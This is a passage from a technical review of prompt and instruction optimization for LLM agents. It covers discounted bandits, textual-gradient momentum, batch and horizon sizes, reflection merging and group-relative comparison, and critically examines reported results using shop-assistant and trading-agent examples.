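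Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyzed two versions that forget. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by $\gamma$, a number below 1, at each round. If $X_s$ is the reward in round $s$, the estimate for arm $i$ at round $t$ is

$$\bar X_t(i) = \frac{1}{N_t(i)} \sum_{s \,:\, \text{arm } i \text{ played}} \gamma^{t-s} X_s, \qquad N_t(i) = \sum_{s \,:\, \text{arm } i \text{ played}} \gamma^{t-s}.$$

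Sliding-window UCB uses only the last $\tau$ rounds and gives them equal weight. For an arm that the algorithm plays every round, $\gamma = 0.8$ soon gives the same result as an exponential average with a weight of 0.2 on the newest score.

Unlike the exponential average, the bonus makes the algorithm return to unused arms. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_t(i)}$, and $N_t(i)$ shrinks while an arm is unused, so the bonus grows until the algorithm tries the arm again. An instruction that failed in a falling market gets another chance later because the old evidence against it counts for less.

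Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms for 10,000 rounds. The first arm succeeded 50% of the time, the second 30%, and the third 40%, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the third succeeded 90% of the time. Ordinary UCB switched to the third arm quickly but took a very long time to switch back, because after 2,000 plays at 90%, a plain average needs about 8,000 more at 40% before it falls to 50%. The two versions that forget old results, discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB, recovered much faster. The sliding window did slightly better than discounting, and *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) adds that it lets the user delete old data. However, the user must still store every result inside the window.

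The right speed of forgetting depends on how often conditions change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and change abruptly $\Upsilon$ times in $T$ rounds, Garivier and Moulines suggest

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac14\sqrt{\frac{\Upsilon}{T}}, \qquad \tau = 2\sqrt{\frac{T \log T}{\Upsilon}}.$$

With this formula, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) uses a discount of 0.95 for 20 changes in 500 rounds and 0.984 for 10 changes in 2,500. For a trader with 50 weekly scores a year and four changes in the market, the formulas give a discount of 0.93 and a window of 14 weeks. Putting a weight of 0.2 on the newest score amounts to a discount of 0.8, which the formula would give only if conditions changed in 64% of rounds. By this standard, that weight discounts old scores very quickly. However, the formula allows for noise as large as the whole reward scale, so steadier scores could justify discounting old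 ones faster than it suggests.

Gradual drift needs a different setting. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) replaces the number of changes with $V$, a limit on the total movement in average rewards, and for $K$ arms sets

$$\gamma = 1 - K^{-1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V}\right)^{-2/3}.$$

If the shop has four instructions and expects success rates to move by a total of 50 percentage points over 1,000 conversations, the discount comes to 0.996 per conversation. The total weight of the evidence levels off at about 250 conversations' worth.

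Both formulas need a forecast of how much conditions will change. The trader faces drift and late rewards at once, but the algorithms handle only drift. Pike-Burke and colleagues' method handles late rewards but not drift.

### Why criticisms do not average

In training a model's weights, momentum is an exponential average of past gradients. It largely cancels opposite estimates for one weight, such as +3 and −2.8, and preserves a direction that keeps recurring.

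Combining opposite pieces of advice produces a longer text that contradicts itself, rather than cancelling them out. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a case from algebra problems in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*. The criticism called for detailed reasoning at the second and fourth updates, but at the sixth it was that the prompt encouraged verbosity.

Accumulated advice also makes the instruction longer. In the same paper, a prompt for sorting questions into six types grew from 35 to 760 tokens. The longer prompt included advice to "log categorizations and review them periodically", which a model can't do if it answers one question and stops. Accuracy still rose from 77.0% to 82.8%, so some of the extra text was useful.

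A summary is shorter, but it can lose the detail that made the advice work. In *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) had three participants improve copies of a prompt on separate data, then merged the copies. Joining the texts end to end gave 69% accuracy on multistep arithmetic, while a model's summary of them gave 55%. The gap was only two points on two other tasks, where asking for a summary with evenly spread information helped. Joining the texts becomes impractical as participants are added, because the prompt eventually exceeds the model's context window. The experiment merged advice from different data rather than different weeks, but a loop that keeps every past criticism has the same tradeoff between length and detail.

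Criticisms may also contain less to accumulate than the comparison with gradients suggests. Melcer and colleagues gave their optimizer model deliberately wrong answers to science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, and found no significant fall in final accuracy. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles in some settings. In a run of 100 updates, performance on the training questions was similar after the last update and after the tenth. Their explanation is that criticism mostly supplies general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely a lesson from one particular question. If so, keeping 50 old criticisms adds little to keeping one. However, the result comes from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks with a single answer, and a record of Mei's conversation contains a more specific lesson than a wrong multiple-choice answer does.

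### Showing the optimizer model its history

The easiest substitute for averaging is to give the optimizer model the old material and have it select what still applies. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) included this as an option in *TextGrad*, the software that made textual gradients popular. The option adds earlier versions of the text being edited to the optimizer model's input. They called this momentum, although the program does no averaging.

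Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DLPO*, applied the idea to the criticisms themselves. They write the combined feedback as

$$G_{\text{final}} = G_{\text{current}} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \gamma^i\, G_{\text{past},\,i},$$

with 0.9 as an example of $\gamma$. In practice, they show the optimizer model the last three criticisms and encourage it to attend more to recent ones. No program multiplies anything by 0.9, so how quickly old advice fades depends on how the model reads the request.

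On two sets of mathematics problems, this textual momentum settled in fewer updates, but its final result was worse and less stable than that of an alternative called textual contrastive learning. Peng and colleagues left momentum out of their recommended combination. The contrastive method samples one high-accuracy and one low-accuracy prompt from the past, then has the optimizer model copy what distinguishes the better prompt and remove what is peculiar to the worse one. Because it uses the old scores to interpret the old prompts, it depends on those scores being right. For the trader, a 13-point gap between two weeks is often luck, in which case the optimizer model would copy features that made no difference.

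The instruction also serves as memory if the optimizer model edits it instead of starting afresh. Peng and colleagues noticed that prompts often looked entirely different after a single update, so they limited how many sentences the model could add, delete or change at once. This keeps most earlier lessons in place.

*Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization* (2024) describes another option, a memory that stores criticisms as text and gives each one a priority score. The program selects some criticisms by priority, and the optimizer model uses them to write a new prompt. If the prompt performs better, their priorities rise; otherwise they fall, and the program deletes any criticism that drops below a threshold. Contradictory advice can stay in the memory until results favor one side. But the priorities of criticisms selected together also rise and fall together, so useless advice can gain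 priority when it is selected alongside useful advice, or when a week's results are good by chance.

### Sampling from past instructions

Ding and colleagues' method, TSGD-M (textual stochastic gradient descent with momentum), averages only the scores. It keeps past prompts whole and draws from them when writing the next one. In the main experiments, it works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on five training questions and have a model write a criticism of it.
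2. Draw a fresh batch of validation questions, score the current prompt on it, and add the result to that prompt's record.
3. For every prompt so far, take the running mean of its validation scores and add a random number. Shortlist the five prompts with the highest totals.
4. Score all five on the same fresh batch and update their running means.
5. Write the next prompt from the shortlist. In the "promptwise" version, the optimizer model works from the prompt that did best on the fresh batch. In the "blockwise" version, it writes 50 tokens at a time, and the program picks one of the five at random to guide each block.
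6. Repeat. Every four updates, score prompts on the full validation set, and finally return the one with the highest full score.

The random numbers in step 3 come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes a prompt's chance of ranking first proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its mean score. The strength of this preference depends on the scale of the scores, so anyone adapting the method should choose it deliberately. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's proofs, a prompt at 85% is only 1.22 times as likely to rank first as one at 65%. If it runs from 0 to 100, a five-point lead makes a prompt 148 times as likely to rank first.

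Ordinary momentum gives recent steps the most weight. Ding and colleagues rejected that approach because prompts don't improve steadily. In one run, the prompt at update 56 scored over 20 percentage points higher on validation than the one at update 24. Unlike a small weight update, a rewrite can produce a very different prompt, so a more recent prompt is not reliably better. TSGD-M therefore weights prompts by performance, and a good early prompt can remain a parent indefinitely.

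The agent in the main tests was GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and revisions. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs with different random seeds. "Reverting" means returning to an earlier prompt whenever a new one scores lower on validation.

| Task | TextGrad, no reverting | TextGrad, reverting | TSGD-M, promptwise | TSGD-M, blockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 81.92 | 77.40 | 83.36 | 85.44 |
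| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.35 | 91.20 | 91.96 | 92.64 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.15 | 93.74 | 94.04 | 93.98 |
| MATH (algebra) | 84.67 | 85.42 | 86.78 | 86.45 |
| HotpotQA (questions with documents) | 49.46 | 49.06 | 50.53 | 50.66 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.20 | 37.50 | 38.02 | 38.35 |
| Average | 72.96 | 72.39 | 74.12 | 74.59 |

The paper reports gains of 1.73 and 2.20 points over TextGrad with reverting, which is a weak baseline because it never replaced its initial prompt in the runs whose final prompts the paper prints. TREC alone also accounts for about 60% of the 2.20 points. Against TextGrad without reverting, the gains are 1.16 and 1.63 points. Within these averages, the promptwise gain of 2.1 points on MATH is clear, at about five standard errors, but the blockwise gain of 1.2 points on HotpotQA is only about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to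 chance. With two Gemini 2.5 models, the average gains over TextGrad without reverting were larger, at 3.0 and 3.2 points.

TSGD-M also did better than showing the optimizer model its history. On MATH, TextGrad's own momentum option scored between 83.4% and 85.3% with 3, 5, 9, 12 or 40 earlier prompts shown, and showing more brought no steady improvement. The promptwise version of TSGD-M scored between 85.9% and 87.4% with shortlists of the same sizes. Blockwise writing can join text badly where two blocks meet, as in one resulting prompt that contains "criticalfor".

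Further tests on MATH suggest that the running mean was not the main source of the gain. When the program sampled one past prompt at a time, accuracy was 85.6% with scores from a single batch and 84.9% with running means. With running means, sampling a shortlist of five raised accuracy to 85.3%, and choosing the winner on a shared fresh batch raised it to 86.8%. The small differences may be noise, but the largest increase came from retesting old prompts. Ren and colleagues' POLCA also scores its candidates repeatedly.

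### Old scores in a changing market

All six tasks have one answer or one short response per question, and a program scores it immediately. The questions stay the same throughout, so an algebra prompt that scored 87% at the tenth update would score about 87% at the fiftieth. The trader can't rely on old scores this way, because a high one may reflect conditions that have since changed.

Suppose an instruction to hold Nvidia scores 60 in each of ten rising weeks. The owner sets it aside for ten weeks, then tries it again in a falling market, where it scores 40. Its running mean is still 58.2, so performance weighting would keep choosing it as a parent. With a discount of 0.8 per week, the ten old scores together have a weight of 0.38 against 1 for the new one, and the mean falls to

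$$\frac{0.38 \times 60 + 1 \times 40}{0.38 + 1} \approx 45.5.$$

Ranking past instructions by a discounted mean of their scores would combine the two ideas, though Ding and colleagues didn't test it. The discount should depend on calendar time, because if it depended only on the number of scores an instruction had received, the instruction's record wouldn't change while it was unused.

Scoring old instructions again is a more direct remedy, but the time it takes varies widely. Scoring a shortlist of five on a batch of 50 takes 250 runs per update. The shop, with 100 conversations a day, would need two and a half days of customers, or an afternoon of simulated ones. For the trader, 250 separate five-day scores would take about five years. It could instead run five paper portfolios through the same week, which tests all five instructions in the same market but yields only one noisy score for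 each. If either agent returns to an old parent, the new instruction also loses any good rules added since then.

Late outcomes make all the evidence older. If each score arrives two updates late, an exponential average with a weight of 0.2 uses evidence that is six updates old on average. The owner should date each score by when the agent acted, so that a complaint about a three-week-old conversation doesn't count as recent. Late criticism can also be about a sentence that a revision has already removed. An optimizer model that receives the last three criticisms without version labels may fix the same fault again, for example by adding a second rule about confirmation to an instruction that already has one.

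## Combining many episodes in one revision

An optimizer model that reads a single failed conversation can attribute the failure to anything in it. In Mei Davis's case the agent exchanged two items too early, but if it had also apologized twice and written very long messages, the optimizer could have picked either of those as the cause. Reading more failed conversations helps narrow down the cause, because a real fault is much more likely to recur than an incidental detail.

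Suppose that 20 harmless features of this sort each appear, independently, in 30% of conversations. One failure contains six of them on average. The average number that appear in all of $k$ failures is

$$20 \times 0.3^k,$$

which is about 0.5 for three failures and 0.05 for five. A habit that causes every failure would still be there. Real failures have several causes, so it makes more sense to look for features that are much commoner in failures than in successes. The optimizer model therefore needs some successes too. Otherwise it could blame the greeting, which appears in every failed conversation and in every successful one.

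A feature that recurs across failed episodes still may not have caused the failures. For example, customers who want two things may write longer messages and also be harder to serve, so long messages would keep turning up in failures without causing them.

### More episodes or longer records

The optimizer model can read only so much text at once, and every step shown from one episode takes space from another. Nie and colleagues approximate the length of its input, in tokens, as

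$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}}\,L).$$

$B$ is the batch size and $L$ is the credit horizon in steps. The text under revision takes $c_{\text{code}}$ tokens, each step takes $c_{\text{step}}$, and each episode takes a further $c_{\text{task}}$ for fixed content such as its task description.

Take a shop with a 2,000-token instruction and a budget of 50,000 tokens. Each conversation costs 1,800 tokens for the request, the order records and the verdict, plus 200 per step. Fifteen steps per conversation then leave room for

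$$\frac{50{,}000 - 2{,}000}{1{,}800 + 15 \times 200} = 10$$

conversations. Shorter records make room for more:

| Steps shown | Conversations that fit | Chance that a fault in one conversation in ten occurs at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 26% |
| 6 | 16 | 49% |
| 2 | 21 | 64% |

If each record starts at the beginning of the conversation, six steps are enough to include Mei's hasty exchange at step 5. With two-step records, the optimizer model would receive more conversations in which the fault occurred, but the records would end before it.

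### Testing the horizon and the batch separately

Nie and colleagues used eight Atari games to test how much play a model should see before each revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote Python programs that read the positions of objects on the screen and chose the next action. In one condition it revised the program after a single action and its immediate reward. In the other it first saw a longer stretch of play: 400 actions in Pong, 300 in Breakout, 25 in Space Invaders and 100 in the other five games. Over five trials per game, the longer records gave better programs in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single actions gave better ones in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest.

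The even split is surprising because the paper lists only 20 or 30 revisions per game, so the single-action optimizer received 20 or 30 moments of play in total, compared with 3,000 for the longer record in a game like Freeway. Much of each program probably came from Claude's prior knowledge of the games and from hints the researchers attached to the scores, such as advice to improve the position of the paddle.

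Nie and colleagues suggest that longer records may help in Space Invaders because shooting and moving have delayed consequences. That may be right, but 25 actions cover less than two seconds of play. The experiment compares almost no context with a little, and doesn't test whether longer records help when an agent's mistake shows up a week later.

They tested batch size on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning questions. The optimizer model revised a prompt and a short function that extracts the answer, using one, three or five examples at a time. Every run had 15 revisions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in percent, on questions that the optimizer model had not seen:

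| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages (matching brackets) | 18.3 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 38.9 | 20.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 14.9 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Causal Understanding | 37.5 | 40.8 | 53.1 |
| Disambiguation QA | 53.7 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Boolean Expressions | 17.7 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| Movie Recommendation | 88.9 | 68.3 | 81.0 |
| Boardgame QA | 34.1 | 27.8 | 27.6 |

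No batch size was best on every task. Batches of one example did best on three tasks, batches of three on three, and batches of five on two. Some of these wins are effectively ties. In Dyck Languages, for example, the gap between one example and five is far smaller than the standard errors. Batches of five didn't have the best average either, although over 15 revisions they showed the optimizer model an example 75 times, compared with 15 for batches of one. With larger batches, validation accuracy often rose faster at first and then stalled.

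The best batch size also depended on the software. On Causal Understanding, five examples worked best in the main experiment and in a version built with LangGraph, another agent framework. In a version built with DSPy, a prompt-optimization library, accuracy fell from 47.2% with one example to 27.8% with five. A batch size that works in one project may therefore not work in another, even on the same task.

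### The terminal experiment

Nie and colleagues then varied both choices together while revising a harness, the program that gives a model prompts and tools and runs its actions. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it for command-line tasks from the TBLite benchmark. For each revision, Sonnet saw 1, 5 or all 35 training tasks, and 10%, 50% or 100% of each trajectory. The initial harness was either a single file or four modules, which makes 18 configurations in total.

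They included the starting program because it had affected results in two machine-learning competitions. In one, the best result from a starting program with several functions beat 86.6% of the leaderboard, compared with 72.7% for one with a single function. In the other, the single-function program did better, beating 75.6% of the leaderboard compared with 54.6%.

The table gives the TBLite success rate for each configuration, with the single-file harness first and the modular one second:

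| Tasks per revision | 10% of each record | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 / 0.400 | 0.467 / 0.600 | 0.467 / 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.467 / 0.533 | 0.800 / 0.600 | 0.400 / 0.600 |
| 35 | 0.600 / 0.667 | 0.533 / 0.600 | 0.467 / 0.533 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that performance is sensitive to all three choices. For instance, with the single file and five tasks, changing only the horizon moves the score between 0.400 and 0.800.

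But each score comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The average across the grid is 0.533, so the standard error of one score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{15}} \approx 0.13.$$

With this much independent random variation, the best and worst of eighteen equally good harnesses would score about 0.47 apart. The actual scores range from 0.333 to 0.800, which is also a gap of 0.47.

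That calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck. All 18 harnesses faced the same 15 tasks, so an easy set would have raised every score together, and the chance differences between harnesses are smaller than 0.13. The researchers also ran each harness on 15 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.41. This hints at some real differences between harnesses, although with only 18 points it could be due to chance. The harness that scored 0.800 on TBLite scored only 0.267 on the second set, where the best score was 0.400.

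Averages over six configurations are steadier than individual cells. The average success rate was 0.53 with 10% of each record, 0.60 with half and 0.47 with all of it. It was 0.47 with one task per revision and 0.57 with either 5 or 35. These averages mildly favor partial records and more than one task per revision, but they don't show which cell is best. Nie and colleagues also observe that, with one task per revision, extending the horizon from 10% to 50% of the record hurt the single-file harness, though only by one task out of 15, and helped the modular one.

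### The two-thirds rule

A grid like this is expensive, so the same team looked for a rule that would carry over to new work. They define

$$\rho = \frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{step}}},$$

the number of steps that would take up as much space as the fixed cost of one episode. In TBLite this is about 12, and a horizon of about eight steps did well, which is two-thirds of $\rho$. They propose the same fraction elsewhere:

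$$L^{*} \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,\rho.$$

Under this rule, steps fill 40% of each episode's space, and the fixed material fills the other 60%. In the shop example, $\rho$ is 1,800/200 = 9, so the developer should give the optimizer model six steps from each of 16 conversations. The developer can estimate the token counts from about ten trial runs.

Nie and colleagues tested the rule on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks where $\rho$ is about 76 and the target horizon is therefore 51 steps. At each of five budgets between 60,000 and 480,000 tokens, they tried three ways of dividing the space, then picked the one whose horizon was closest to 51. They scored the results on 53 test tasks. The next table gives the average shortfall from the best of the three divisions, along with a test in the reverse direction:

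| Rule set on, then tested on | Two-thirds rule | Longest horizon | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, then DeepSWE | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| DeepSWE, then TBLite | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.082 |

Almost all of the 0.038 comes from one budget, where 13 episodes of eight steps scored 0.441 and six episodes of 31 steps scored 0.626.

The DeepSWE test was coarse, with only three horizons to choose from at each budget: about 20 steps, roughly 50, and about 110 to 160. The rule picked the middle one every time, as would any fraction between roughly a half and one. It beat the longest horizon at four of the five budgets, by 0.026 on average, with a standard error of about 0.012 based on the variation between budgets. This is decent evidence for avoiding both extremes, but very little evidence for two-thirds in particular.

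The formula also has no term for delay. If the fixed material attached to each conversation doubled in length, the rule would give twice as many steps, even though the agent's mistakes would happen in the same places. A developer using the rule should at least check that the horizon reaches the point where most failures begin.

Using more context helped surprisingly little. On DeepSWE, the best score rose from 0.237 with 60,000 tokens to 0.267 with 480,000. On TBLite, the best result came with 65,000 tokens, and results were worse with 123,000 and 247,000.

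### When more examples make the revision worse

Ding and colleagues directly measured how larger batches affect accuracy, using TextGrad on algebra problems, again with GPT-4o as the optimizer model. When every revision used the whole training set, accuracy rose until the set reached 50 examples, then fell as more were added.

The team couldn't go past about 110 examples. Each took roughly 910 tokens, including 700 for the agent's reasoning, so GPT-4o's 128,000-token window would hold at most 140 even without the prompt. The decline therefore began well before the window was full. Ding and colleagues call this an "implicit context wall" and attribute it to the difficulty of finding useful evidence in a very long input.

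Small batches made it possible to use all 350 training examples, and batches of ten beat the best full-batch result by more than one percentage point on the test. But the number of revisions also differed, since two passes through 350 examples in batches of ten allow 70 revisions, while a full-batch run gets only two. This difference can't explain the drop in full-batch performance beyond 50 examples, because every full-batch run had two revisions.

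Batches of five gave unstable results, including the swing of more than 20 validation points between updates 24 and 56. Batches of ten were somewhat more stable. A small batch may also contain no errors to correct. If the agent solves 85% of the problems, the chance of this is 44% for a batch of five and 20% for a batch of ten. In one published example of an all-correct batch, the criticism was only that the prompt needed no feedback.

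With batches of 100 examples, the criticism became a long list of separate problems and changed direction between updates. The researchers prefer the criticism from batches of ten, which they consider specific and practical. Their printed example falls short of that description, since it mostly tells the model that correctness comes first and that it should double-check its calculations.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may handle larger batches. But bigger budgets helped little in the DeepSWE experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 was the optimizer, which suggests that the problem persists.

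### Merging in small groups

One alternative, used by ACE, is to read each episode separately and combine only the conclusions. One model writes a reflection on each episode, and another, the curator, turns a batch of reflections into new entries in a playbook that the agent reads. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this also becomes less accurate when the curator reads too many reflections at once. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, accuracy fell from 87.0% with one reflection at a time to 72.5% with 100, and the playbook shrank from 264 entries to 21.

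Li and colleagues conclude that a curator given many reflections at once keeps broad patterns and discards the specific advice that helps most. The agent marked 19 entries as helpful at least three times when the curator received one reflection at a time, but none when it received 100 together. This happened even though all the reflections fit in the model's context window and the curator's prompt already asked for concise, specific, actionable additions.

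Part of this contrast comes from the number of calls to the curator. One pass through 250 training questions takes 250 calls in the first case and three in the second, so the curator wrote more entries per call with the large batch, about seven instead of one. Entries in a playbook that changes only three times also have fewer chances to receive a mark. The loss of accuracy is still real, and it also appears with GEPA in place of ACE. Over three runs per setting, accuracy on Formula was about 85.6% with batches of 5, 10 or 25, 80.7% with 50 and 77.1% with 80, with standard deviations of about one point or less.

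Combee replaces the single large merge with several small ones:

1. Run $n$ episodes in parallel and have a model write a reflection on each.
2. Make two copies of every reflection and shuffle them.
3. Divide them into about $\sqrt{n}$ groups, and have the curator turn each group into a proposed update.
4. Have the curator merge the proposals into one update, and apply it.

With 100 episodes, this means about ten groups and a final merge of ten proposals, so no single call has to read all the reflections. The copies give each reflection a second chance to be noticed and to be grouped with a related one.

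On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated phone apps, the results with ACE were:

| Method | Average score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 53.3 | none |
| One reflection at a time | 58.1 | 86 minutes |
| Batches of 10 | 65.4 | 19 minutes |
| Batches of 40 | 55.7 | 5 minutes |
| Combee, batches of 40 | 65.8 | 7 minutes |

Combee recovered the performance lost with the large batch, but ordinary batches of ten did about as well. On Formula with GEPA, both reached 85.7%, but Combee took about 460 seconds and batches of ten took about 2,070, so Combee's main benefit is speed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores were 32.2% without a playbook, 37.9% with one reflection at a time and 35.6% with Combee. These are 28, 33 and 31 successes out of 87 attempts each, which are too close to rank the three conditions.

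The value of the copies is less certain than that of the groups. With GEPA, a second copy raised accuracy on Formula from 80.3% to 85.7%. With ACE, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.5%, but the same two-copy setting scores 82.5% elsewhere in the paper, so this gain may be noise. A third copy didn't help in any of the four comparisons.

Li and colleagues name three kinds of reflection that this method can handle badly. A rare reflection may disappear in the merging. If two reflections contradict each other and land in different groups, the conflict goes to the final merge, which no longer has the original reflections. Reflections that depend on one another, or on their order, may end up in different groups. The shuffled copies make this less likely but can't rule it out.

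Rare reflections are hard to preserve because the purpose of combining episodes is to favor patterns that recur. A fault that affects only gift-card refunds, once in 100 conversations, looks just like an accident. The shop could group conversations by type of request before merging, so that ten gift-card failures from a month of records end up together.

Other systems also read each trajectory separately before combining the results. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), a model proposes one edit per trajectory, and the system then consolidates the edits into a single document of procedures. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) describes a version in which a model lists the patterns of success and failure in each trajectory, then repeatedly merges the lists in groups until one remains.

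### Summarizing first

Shortening the reflections before merging them can remove nearly all the benefit of learning. Li and colleagues tested this on Formula, where the model scored 64.0% with no learning. With GEPA and batches of 50, accuracy was 81.0% from the full reflections and 66.0% from summaries. With ACE, summarizing made little difference (74.5% from the full reflections and 75.5% from summaries). Summarizing each reflection and then condensing the summaries gave 65.0% with GEPA and 72.5% with ACE. Choosing one representative reflection from each cluster of similar ones gave 72.0% with GEPA and 69.0% with ACE.

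These results fit the earlier experiment in which Chen and colleagues merged prompts from separate participants and lost accuracy by summarizing. But *AgentGrad* (2026) reports the opposite. In that method, a program groups criticisms that call for similar corrections, and a model then writes one general criticism for each group. The paper compares this with random groups and with simply joining the criticisms end to end:

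| How the criticisms are combined | HotpotQA | PUPA |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt optimization | 46.3 | 84.7 |
| Random groups, joined | 70.9 | 92.2 |
| Random groups, summarized | 71.6 | 94.8 |
| Similar groups, joined | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Similar groups, summarized | 73.9 | 95.2 |

The full method beat random joining by about three points on both tasks, and each score had a standard error of roughly half a point to one point. Most of the gain came from the grouping on HotpotQA and from the summarizing on PUPA.

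A summary keeps what its sources have in common, which may explain the disagreement. Summarizing five criticisms about acting too early can preserve that specific lesson, but 50 criticisms about different faults have little in common beyond something like "be careful". This doesn't explain everything, since summarizing helped on PUPA even with random groups. How the criticisms are combined also matters less than having them at all. On HotpotQA, the crudest method achieved 24.6 of the 27.6 points gained.

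### Comparing attempts at the same task

If the optimizer model compares Mei's failure with another customer's success, it may credit the agent for an easier request. GRPO avoids this in weight training by comparing several attempts at one task, and Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapted the comparison so that it produces written lessons in place of numbers:

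1. Run the agent several times on each task and score every attempt.
2. Keep only the tasks with both good and bad attempts.
3. Have the model summarize each attempt separately.
4. Give the model the summaries for one task, along with the existing library of lessons. It explains why some attempts did better and writes a short lesson.
5. Give the model all the lessons from the batch. It adds lessons to the library, deletes or modifies old ones, or leaves the library alone.
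6. Put the library in the agent's prompt and repeat.

With five attempts per task, step 2 keeps 94% of the tasks the agent completes half the time, 41% of those it completes 90% of the time, and about 10% of those it completes 2% of the time. So the method learns most from tasks the agent can sometimes do.

The mathematics experiment used 100 training problems, five attempts at each and three passes. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a tool for running code, and the learning cost about $18. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts at every problem:

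| Source of the lessons | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Model writes lessons without attempting problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Attempts compared, correct answers withheld | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| One attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five attempts compared | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Generic advice from the model did not help, so the lessons must have contained something from the attempts. The score fell from 73.3 to 69.3 with one attempt per problem, which supports comparing attempts at the same problem. But this is weaker evidence than Cai and colleagues suggest, because that version also had a fifth as many attempts to learn from. A fairer test would give it 500 different problems, with one attempt at each. The gain of 5.4 points on AIME 2025 was the largest of six gains with DeepSeek models, and the smallest was 1.1.

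On WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites, lessons from another 100 tasks raised the score from 63.2% to 67.8%. A weaker model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5% on a 51-question subset of the test, a difference of only one correct answer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method may need a capable model.

All the attempts in a group follow the same instruction, so comparing them can reveal a good habit that the agent shows only sometimes, such as asking Mei what else she wants. The model can then turn that habit into a rule. The comparison can't show whether a sentence already in the instruction is helping, because every attempt included it. The differences between successes and failures may also be luck. If the simulated customer happened to mention the bottle early in the two successful attempts, the model could write a lesson about something else the agent did in them.

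A lesson is more credible when it recurs across tasks. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that contrasts high-scoring and low-scoring trajectories across a whole batch and records which runs support each lesson. A developer could use this record to delete lessons that rest on one lucky run. The system also saves correct steps from failed runs, which might be lost by comparing only final scores.

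The shop can make these comparisons only with simulated customers, since a real customer won't bring the same request five times. The trader can compare several paper portfolios from one week. But if Nvidia rises that week, the best portfolio will probably be the one that held the most Nvidia, and the lesson will be to buy more of it. The optimizer model needs comparisons from many different weeks before it can distinguish a sound way of choosing stocks from a lucky pick.

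## Finding the decisive step by reading or re-running an episode

Comparing many episodes shows which habits tend to go with failure, but the comparison depends on an account of what went wrong in each one. A language model can write that account after reading the record, or a developer can return to a suspect step, change it, and see whether the outcome changes. Reading takes a few model calls, but the resulting account is often wrong. Re-running gives much better evidence, but it takes a lot of compute, and many environments don't allow it.

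### From an outcome to written blame

The simplest reading method is Reflexion (2023), in which the agent rereads notes on its earlier failures. Each note covers a whole attempt, so it assigns credit only if it happens to mention the right step. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Reflexion on four tasks in a small grid world, where performance improved quickly and then stalled. One Reflexion note was advice to look for chances to move closer to the goal, which is good advice at every step and so doesn't help identify the decisive one.

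TextGrad assigns blame by passing criticism backward along the links between the parts of a system. Suppose an instruction and a question produce an answer, and an evaluation grades it. One model call uses the evaluation to explain how to improve the answer. A second call receives the instruction, the answer and that criticism, and explains how to improve the instruction. A third rewrites the instruction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use at most one criticism call per link, and if a text feeds several later results, the program collects a criticism from each. Trace, a related system, instead gives the optimizer model the relevant part of the recorded computation graph all at once.

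In a 15-step conversation, the instruction feeds all 15 actions, so it would collect 15 criticisms even if only one action caused the failure. If every action also feeds every later one, there are another $15 \times 14 / 2 = 105$ links to criticize. Each call requests an improvement to the text, which can easily lead a model to treat the text as faulty. TextGrad's original tests covered code, science questions, reasoning prompts, molecules and radiotherapy plans, so they provide little evidence about long conversations.

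### One failed conversation

In *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) collect criticism after each turn from a model that has seen only the conversation so far. This model predicts the user's mood and whether the conversation will succeed, explains why, and suggests an improvement. The system then summarizes these comments, and another model uses the summary to rewrite the instruction.

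Here is how this might work on Mei Davis's failed conversation, with invented forecasts that start at 0.5:

| Step | What happens | Forecast of success afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The agent identifies Mei, finds her order and picks the cheapest bed and chair | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 5 | It exchanges both items | 0.7 | +0.1 |
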